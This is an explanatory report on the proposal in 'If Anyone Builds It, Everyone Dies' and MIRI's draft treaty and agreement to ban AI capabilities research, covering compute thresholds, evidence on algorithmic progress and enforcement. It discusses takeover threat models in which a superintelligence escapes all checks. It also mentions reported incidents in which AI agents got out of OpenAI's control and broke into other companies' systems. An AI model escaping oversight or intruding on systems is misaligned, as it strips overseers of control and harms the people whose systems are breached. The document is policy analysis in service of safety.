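# The call in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" to ban AI capabilities research

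## What the book and its draft treaty would forbid

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025. In the last chapters, they ask governments to agree by treaty to stop the development of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Much of their plan concerns hardware, with states gathering AI chips in places they can monitor and capping the size of the systems anyone may train. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to end capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able or cheaper to train or run, as distinct from research on making them safe.

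Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares is its president, and Malo Bourgon is its chief executive. For about two decades, MIRI worked mainly on the technical problem of how to build such machines without disaster. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said that period ended around 2022 and that its work since then has been "raising an alarm".

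The book argues that developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it line by line and have no method for choosing those goals. It concludes that a superintelligence would pursue goals of its own, would want the resources that people live on, and would win any contest over them. Its authors therefore expect human extinction if anyone builds one with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase quoted from the book in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

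The proposal appears in three texts, which differ on what researchers could still do. The book presents it to general readers. The book's website adds *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the draft treaty), whose drafters say they have no expertise in international law and describe their numbers as best guesses. In November 2025, Scher and three other members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an agreement (the MIRI agreement) that reuses much of the draft treaty word for word.

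### Training, compute and algorithmic progress

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust those numbers little by little until the model does better on some measure. Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pre-training it learns general patterns from an enormous body of data, and in post-training developers fit it to particular tasks and ways of responding. Inference is the use of a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

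Training and inference both need compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it takes. These counts are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. Both treaty texts measure hardware speed against one chip, the NVIDIA H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A set of other chips with the same total speed as ten H100s counts as ten H100-equivalents.

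A model's capability depends on more than compute. Researchers also find better training methods, data and model designs, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress. A limit on FLOP does not restrict it, which is the main reason the book calls for a limit on research too.

### The limits on chips and training

Under the book's proposal, states would gather AI chips in monitored places, set a very low limit on the number anyone may keep elsewhere, and ban the publication of research into more efficient AI. According to a note in the draft treaty, its limit of 16 H100-equivalents is twice what the book mentions as clearly safe, so the book's figure is eight. The authors are open to an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

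The draft treaty turns the hardware requests into numbers. A new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, would apply them.

| What somebody wants to do | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Train a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report first; the agency may monitor, delay or pause the run |
| Train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
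| Post-train a model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility open to inspection |

Someone with a lawful private cluster could break the training ban, but only very slowly. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach the reporting line of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and the ban at 10^24 FLOP after two years without a pause. Real training runs fall short of rated speed, so the true times are longer, and with the book's limit of eight chips they double. Scher and colleagues, who keep the same numbers, say the chip limit is meant to make such a violation slow.

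The ban on large training runs would have covered models already in wide use in 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about five times the cap. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but they could not improve them much, because the draft treaty counts any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, which is subject to the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP.

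Developers in the middle band would have to submit their training code and a FLOP estimate before they start, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. Approval would be automatic if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though it could extend the deadline. Its governing council could, by a two-thirds vote, make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, including for runs above the cap. States would presume that any unauthorized run beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

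Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit spares nearly all private individuals. Universities are closer to the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the later agreement compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The definition also makes it hard to split a large cluster into small ones on paper. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are joined by fast links, or share a workload, so three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find all clusters over the limit and move them into declared facilities.

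### Article VIII: the research rules

The research ban itself is in *Article VIII* of the draft treaty. It creates a legal category, Restricted Research, and work belongs to it if it meets any one of five descriptions:

1. Better methods for creating frontier models, where "better" means more capable models or more efficient development, deployment or use.
2. Ways of training a model across scattered machines, or on hardware that consumers can buy.
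3. Kinds of AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The first description covers most of what machine-learning researchers do to improve large models. Elsewhere in the treaty, the drafters list the methods they mean: the architecture of the model, the algorithms that adjust its parameters, the way developers break text into pieces for it, the selection and generation of training data, and the division of work among chips. Even a method that brings only a small gain is covered. The definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, and the drafters give prompting, the wording of instructions to a model, as an example. Software that gives a finished model tools and lets it work through long tasks seems to be excluded for the same reason, though it can add a good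 deal to what the model can do.

The third description covers all AI research outside machine learning, the family of methods in which a system learns from data and to which nearly all current AI belongs. Research on programs that reason by explicit logical rules, for example, would be Restricted Research from the first day, without anyone having to show that it was dangerous or even promising. The treaty also defines AI broadly, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Scher and colleagues keep that definition but concede that it is possibly too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

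A Research Controls division inside the agency would sort all Restricted Research into two classes. Controlled Research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available for the division to review. Banned Research would have to stop everywhere, including in private firms, universities and state laboratories. Article VIII gives no rule for the sorting and no example of either class. Two governments could therefore both read the text correctly and sign it, one expecting a supervised research field and the other expecting hardly any research to continue.

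Every member state would send a representative to the division that sorts research. The division would answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie and could move them, including the outer boundary of Restricted Research. In an urgent case, the agency's Director-General could change the boundaries immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change in place longer would require approval from a 15-member Executive Council, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended and all voted, six states could approve a change to what AI researchers around the world may study.

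The draft treaty would also forbid helping with Banned Research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, supplying controlled tools or chips for it, or arranging collaborations. This meets the book's demand about publication and goes further, since a seminar or a grant could break the rule even if nothing were published. However, this provision binds only governments, and their duty to police private people covers only the research itself. A government that wanted to stop a professor from lecturing on a banned method would have to write that into its own law.

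Article VIII also does not exempt safety research. The drafters clearly want such research to continue, because another article invites states to fund work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside them). But a training method that makes a model both more obedient and more useful fits the first description as written, and the division would have to decide how to treat it.

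### What the MIRI agreement changes

The MIRI agreement keeps the thresholds for training and chips but narrows the research ban. By MIRI's account, the new Article VIII restricts research that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or that undermines verification, which is how states check that others are complying. It expressly permits all other research, as well as narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The draft treaty has similar exceptions, but they apply only to training runs and not to research.

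The largest change is to the first of the five descriptions. The draft treaty's version covers any improvement in capability or efficiency. The new text covers only training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" what a model can do, in the direction of superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the compute that developers need to build one. A technique that cuts the cost of training by a few per cent is Restricted Research under the draft treaty but probably not under the MIRI agreement. Many such small gains can add up to a dramatic one, and the agreement sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" or "dramatically", so the technical body that replaces the agency would still have to decide how large a gain is too large.

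Scher and colleagues would also loosen the limits on work on other kinds of AI. They would start by restricting certain research related to machine learning, and extend the restrictions to other approaches later if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The rules on distributed training, chip design and chip manufacturing change little, so the revision benefits researchers in machine learning and other kinds of AI but makes almost no difference to hardware engineers.

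The revision loosens the limits on research but partly offsets this with stricter rules on training. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can go ahead if the agency does not respond. For such a run, the MIRI agreement requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and it allows only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. A researcher could therefore lawfully discover a modest improvement but not try it in any run larger than a week's work for sixteen H100s until the technical body had added it to the list. Scher and colleagues also propose treating novel methods in such a run as evidence of restricted research, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that leaves modest improvements legal.

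The draft treaty and the MIRI agreement also differ in who has control. The draft treaty's council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected to two-year terms. Each member has one vote and none has a veto, so the other members could outvote the United States or China on where to set the limits on research. The MIRI agreement's council begins with only the United States and China, which may admit others. Its decisions need consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body does. The Director-General could still tighten the research rules in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it.

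### The position in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares did not write the MIRI agreement and might not agree with its narrower wording. Scher and colleagues thank Soares for comments on earlier versions but say that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the result. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited by the prospect, but they consider the restrictions necessary.

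MIRI's newsletter of 30 June, *Announcing* (2026), called for an international halt to frontier AI development and presented the agreement as a demonstration that such a halt is possible. By then MIRI had condensed the fifty-page report into the *Summary* for general readers, which still includes the research rules. There MIRI describes limits on large training runs as "a solid start" that falls short, because advances in algorithms and hardware would keep making a dangerous system easier to train. In its published texts, MIRI has changed its position on research once, in November 2025, when it replaced a ban that could reach any improvement with one aimed at large improvements. The 2026 summary keeps the narrower ban.

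For the book's first anniversary, Soares (2026) wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome" is that everyone on Earth will die. This is slightly less absolute than the book's title. Soares added that a weaker claim, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, had become mainstream among AI researchers. A day later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, including the summer's incidents in which AI agents got out of OpenAI's control and broke into other companies' systems.

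By November MIRI was addressing a much wider public, with a campaign video and plans for cinema screenings and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but doubted it would persuade newcomers, because neither the video nor the campaign's website explained what superintelligence is.

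## Why the authors want research restricted as well as computing power

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a limit on research because they do not expect a limit on chips to stay effective by itself. Scher and colleagues explain that if governments cap compute while researchers keep improving training methods, the best system anyone can train under the cap gets better every year. To compensate, governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered the computers people have at home. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which leaves stopping the research as the remaining option.

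The authors describe three ways research could defeat a cap on computing power. The first is steady progress, which regulators could see coming and which cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold each year. The second is a sudden jump, which might give regulators little warning. The authors' example is the transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, which they credit with a 7.2-fold saving on its own. The third is a new approach to AI that replaces deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) and needs far less computing power.

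### Where the 3× and 7.2× come from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated both figures from about 230 language models of the years 2012 to 2023. They compared the models on standard collections of text, where the test is how well a model predicts the next word. The prediction error, or loss, falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow:

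L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Ho and colleagues added time to this formula by treating each later model as if it had more parameters and training data than it did, and they estimated from the data how fast that bonus grows. Their best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

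They compared 103 models that use the transformer design with 127 that do not. The design lowers the removable part of the loss by about 4.6%. At a budget of 10^25 FLOP, a developer without it would need 7.2 times as much compute to do equally well, which is equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The interval around the 7.2 estimate is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

These are now the older estimates, and they cover only pre-training. Ho and colleagues also warned against extrapolating them across very different scales, and found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. Small models would have to do roughly that before home computers became dangerous.

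### What a threefold fall would do to the chip limit

Sixteen H100s are the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, they perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second and need four years to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap. If research cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after three years it needs only 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the cluster can perform in 54 days. To keep the four-year delay, governments would have to monitor every cluster above 5.3 H100s after one year, above 1.8 after two and above 0.6 after three, when even a single chip would exceed the limit. A little over a year later, the training run falls below 10^22 FLOP and the developer no longer has to report it.

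MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a starting figure of 730 days instead of four years. The shorter time is consistent with running at the same half speed but in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the other times too.

The capability in this example is what 10^24 FLOP can achieve when the agreement begins. MIRI did not think that even the leading models of 2025, which used more, were dangerous yet in the relevant sense. The danger lies at some higher level that nobody can specify. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with present methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, it would fall under the cap in a little over six years. MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the methods and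 data that exist when the agreement starts, and the research limits are meant to keep better methods from worsening the odds.

### Faster estimates

Data on recent models suggest a much steeper fall, at least for one kind of progress. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI agreement's four authors, estimated how much less compute later developers need to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. Scher used compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of the index, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them.

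The slopes varied from about 2× a year at one level to almost 30,000× at another. Their average, using weights Scher chose by judgment, is 57×, rounded up in the title *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The median is 16×. Taking other studies into account, Scher estimates 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. When Scher posted the work on LessWrong, one reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44× and the same median. The reader withdrew the objection and still called the method unreliable, but agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress.

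The 60× and the 3× measure different things, so the first does not replace the second. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training gains in predicting text. Scher also counted gains from post-training, and scored models on benchmarks. Scher's comparison was between leaders and followers, and a follower can learn from the leader. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model's compute count leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Catch-up rates therefore show how fast an existing capability spreads. They are much weaker evidence of how soon anyone could reach superintelligence, since there is no superintelligent model to copy. Small developers could still catch up with existing models above the cap, which would stay in use, but distillation alone would not take them much further.

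Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which surveys the estimates and gives its writer's own views, gives a best guess of a 10× gain a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. It attributes a good part of the gain to better training data. A ban on new algorithms alone would not cover work on data, but the draft treaty's list of restricted methods includes selecting and generating data.

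How long a fixed chip limit would last depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Work of 16 H100s fits on one chip after | A 10^24 FLOP run shrinks to 10^22 after |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× (best guess in Epoch AI's survey) | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 16× (catch-up, median) | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
| 60× (catch-up, weighted average) | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

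### Whether better methods depend on more compute

Every row of that table assumes that methods would improve as fast under a cap as they did without one. If that progress depends on ever larger training runs, a cap would slow it too, and a separate ban on research would add less.

The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and then together, to measure how much each had reduced the compute needed. Most had reduced it by less than a factor of two. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, about 10^22 FLOP,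 they estimate that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. A later correction to the balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they counted come to a factor of 2.6, which is less than a year of progress at the 3× rate.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent yearly progress came from growing budgets, which steadily increased the gains from two old inventions. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Even a large improvement in algorithms would then yield limited gains until more compute was available.

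However, the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and left out the gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The writer of Epoch AI's survey points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

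MIRI's own staff have also produced evidence on the other side. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power the original experiments had needed. A limit of eight H100s, the book's figure, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. It would have allowed the transformer, whose inventors used eight older chips with a combined speed less than a tenth of one H100's. Sixteen H100s at half speed could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about an hour and a half.

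Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap would then hinder research more than it would have in the past, though researchers short of compute would probably look for ideas that need less of it.

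Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), working outside MIRI, reach a similar view in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They conclude that hardware limits could slow progress but would not stop it. In their tests of small language models at two sizes, improvements that do not depend on scale gave a combined saving in computing power of up to 3.5-fold. Others made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

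These results fit together if good ideas often take little computing power to find but a lot to exploit. A cap would then let researchers discover the next transformer on a lawful cluster but deny them most of its benefit. This makes 3× a year look too high as a forecast for a world with a cap, although nobody has measured the right figure. A research ban would also have a different job, which is to stop ideas from accumulating under the cap. Otherwise, a government that later broke the agreement by running a large data centre could use all of them at once.

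### Routes around large training runs

The argument for the ban is harder to test where it concerns new kinds of AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, gives a reason to worry about them even if the 3× figure is doubtful. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than tenfold, and it dismisses the 8-month halving time as mostly an artefact of method. Yet its author expects a different kind of AI eventually to replace language models and to need very little compute. If that happened, the history of language models would be a poor guide, and a cap based on it would offer little protection.

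There is no evidence yet of a dangerous approach to AI outside machine learning, but the draft treaty's blanket restriction on such work would cover one if it exists. The MIRI agreement's plan to add other approaches later leaves a great deal of harmless work unrestricted, but it relies on somebody recognising the danger in time.

Another possible gap is inference, the running of a finished model. Developers can often get better answers by letting a model work for longer, and neither the training cap nor the research rules seem to cover this. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined the problem during a fellowship at MIRI. The resulting post, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. In models from every period, scores rose as the models produced more tokens (the pieces of text in which they work), then levelled off. To get 70%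 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training compute used 111,300. Extra inference could therefore make up for less training, using about 14 times as many tokens (the post's summary gives a ratio nearer 25). Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should allow for what inference can add.

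The post is less reassuring about synthetic data. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a successor on the best results, and repeat the process. Public data do not show whether any company has made this work. But the cost of running a model of a given ability through the Artificial Analysis index has been falling about 73-fold a year, so this kind of training data is getting cheaper to generate. The training caps would apply to each successor, and a ban on new ways of generating training data might cover the method. But if developers already knew the method when the agreement began, they could keep using it in small runs.

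### Objections to the premise

The case for restricting research depends on superintelligence being dangerous enough to justify stopping work that people would otherwise welcome. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier takes the risk from AI seriously but finds the case for near-certain extinction unproven. One of Collier's complaints is that the book relies on a fast takeoff, in which AI passes quickly from below human ability to far above it, but hardly argues for one. If progress is more continuous, people will have several chances to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, and what they learn from present models will still apply to later ones. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier does not see how doom would be certain without one.

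Collier also argues that the right policy depends on how an AI takeover would happen. The book's chip limits are based on a scenario in which one superintelligence escapes all checks from other systems and improves its own code until hardware hardly matters. Many safety researchers instead expect several competing AIs to become more capable over years, which would leave time for less drastic measures.

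If self-improvement made hardware almost irrelevant, a chip cap would achieve little, and preventing disaster would depend almost entirely on the research ban. If better methods need more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the cap is more effective and a fast takeoff is less likely. So the evidence that most weakens the case for banning research also weakens part of the case for expecting disaster. Epoch AI's survey writer, speaking personally, still thinks a runaway improvement in software is possible, but less likely than they thought before looking into the evidence.

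Scher and colleagues reply that people don't have to share the book's certainty to support a halt, because even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They add that societies impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

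This is a strong argument for acting even if it requires large sacrifices, but it does not show that a research ban should be part of the response. A ban is justified only if it removes a worthwhile share of the risk that would remain after a cap on chips. The argument also does not rule out milder policies such as licensing. Scher and colleagues oppose those with a separate claim, that nobody, including any regulator, knows how to align a very advanced AI.

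Some people accept the danger but would rather wait before halting development, or halt it only briefly. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because no reliable method exists for predicting when a dangerous capability will appear. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to control its use, which takes more intrusive measures than controlling training. They are more open to a short pause and say that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but that it might not be enough to solve alignment and governments could always end a long halt early.

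A research ban matters more the longer the halt lasts. If progress continued at the 3× rate, a given amount of compute could do three times as much after one year and 243 times as much after five. No fixed cap on compute could stay effective at that rate over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Someone who wants a pause of a year or two could reasonably settle for controls on chips, unless progress is closer to the faster estimates.

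Others hope to shorten the halt by having AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team to do this and later disbanded it, and Anthropic has made it a focus of its alignment work. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are, but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to trust the systems doing the research, or find a way to get honest work from systems they do not trust. The plan is also hard to combine with a research ban. If existing models are not good enough to do the work, making better ones would require the research that the ban would stop.

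## Whether governments would agree to the ban and could enforce it

Even a government that accepted the case for a research ban would hesitate to stop its own researchers unless it could check that its rivals had stopped theirs. Checking is harder for research than for chips, because the only physical trace of a new training method may be some notes and a little code. Article IX, which covers these checks in both treaty texts, therefore relies mainly on tracking people.

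### How states would look for banned research

Each state would have a domestic agency that stays in touch with researchers working near the restricted categories, tells them where the limits are and punishes violations. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, such as a better training method found while working on another problem. These reports would go to the international Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. A government that planned to cheat might therefore learn of the most useful discoveries through its representative.

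The international checks are more intrusive. Under the draft treaty on the book's website, the new agency's staff would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring areas. They could also monitor those people's jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. The MIRI agreement omits the monitoring of whereabouts and has the United States and China conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. A researcher's home state may oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but a researcher who knew of a secret government project might then have to describe it in front of that government's officials.

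Article X of the agreement forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any confidentiality contract that would silence them, and requires member states to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear inspection system has no comparable protection. They also consider paying informants, but warn that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

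A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, which requires the host country to open the site within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence services to monitor the other.

Inspectors would also have some physical evidence, because they would check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods. The technical body could test the resulting models too. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, it would know that methods were improving, even if it could not tell who was responsible. But these checks would miss anyone who experimented below the reporting threshold or saved a discovery for a later, larger run.

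Neither text sets a specific punishment. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for leaking nuclear secrets. A note in both texts suggests that governments explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". This would not cover someone who had only published a faster training method.

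The drafters also suggest giving AI researchers incentives to take other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 to help keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The ban would put many AI researchers out of a job, and those with good alternatives would have less reason to join a secret project.

### How many people governments would have to watch

Scher and colleagues think the checks are practical because few people, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands", have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. The notes to their agreement give figures for several groups:

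| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. Six published model reports and announcements list a total of 2,708 contributors, and the drafters raised the number to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little for their contributors to be counted. A note to the draft treaty quotes an even smaller number from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. In a 2025 interview, he put the number of people worth trusting with a frontier model's huge computing budget at "sub-150".

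Luan's estimate of 150 covers people who can manage an enormous training run, and the limits on chips and training would already stop them from running one. The research ban also has to reach people who could find a better method on a small cluster. Barnett's history of past innovations suggests that finding one often takes little hardware, so the relevant group is probably closer in size to the 70,000 conference-goers than to Luan's 150. A state could keep records on 70,000 people, but it could not interview them often or assign an auditor to each.

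Chips are much easier to track. They come from a few factories, draw a lot of power, and would appear in a register that each state updates every 90 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a research project with many people and chips, but concede that research on another kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

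A ban with such gaps could still slow the field considerably. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, so many would leave the work if it lost its funding, journals and respectability. That should reduce the steady progress that comes from thousands of people building on one another's results. The ban would do much less to stop a small group from secretly developing a new approach that needs little compute, and a cap on chips also offers the least protection against such an approach.

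### When AI systems do the research

Article IX assumes that the researchers are human. The drafters had a reason for this. According to Scher and colleagues, the AIs that existed in August 2025 did not "obviously seem capable enough" for their use to substantially advance progress toward superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore focus on whether anyone was training a new model and worry less about how people used existing ones.

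By November 2026 this assumption looked much weaker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to the magazine Reason.

The estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks. It does not show that AI can do research without people, so tracking leading researchers would still be useful. But if AI makes each of them more productive, a secret project would need fewer of them. The project would then be harder to notice, and there would be fewer people who might report it.

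If AI models learn to do all the work of AI research, a system that enforces the ban through interviews and employment records would miss most of the researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. These automated researchers would need chips, so inspectors could find large groups of them, but would have difficulty telling what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent training in a data centre that is only supposed to run finished models. But slow cables would not show whether a finished model is designing a better training method or writing accounting software. To find out, somebody would have to monitor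 what users ask the model to do.

AI companies already watch for some kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough this monitoring is. As a fallback, their agreement requires owners to switch off AI hardware if inspectors cannot be confident that it is free of prohibited activity. If that includes banned research, and AI systems become better at doing such research, this rule could shut down much of the existing AI that the ban was meant to leave in use. The rule would still not reach models downloaded to private clusters of up to sixteen H100s, where no inspector would be present.

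This is an argument for acting quickly, and Scher and colleagues make it. They say their plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, and that monitoring could become harder, or even impossible, as capabilities advance. But a treaty signed in 2027 would have to cover the models that exist by then, and Article IX as written does not deal with research by AI systems.

### Cheating, holdout states and the use of force

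An agreement between a few countries would delay AI development only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while sales to non-members would be refused by default.

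*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues that no government would hold out if it understood the danger, because its own people would die too. The page compares this with North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them. It adds that if a reckless leader went ahead anyway, an alliance of frightened great powers could warn that it would treat the project as a threat to its survival.

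This reply depends heavily on how likely leaders think disaster is. The page concedes that some state might take the risk if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but says the true odds are far worse. Scher and colleagues ask governments to support a halt even if they put the risk at only 10%, and a government that believed that figure might gamble too. A 10% risk may persuade cautious states to sign but fail to deter a reckless one from cheating, in which case the agreement would have to rely on coercion.

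Article XII of the MIRI agreement sets out how members could stop work towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would begin with measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member with credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence, which includes illegal research, could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. The attack would have to be proportionate and could not be a pretext for conquest or regime change. The Council would review such actions, but a state would not need its permission first.

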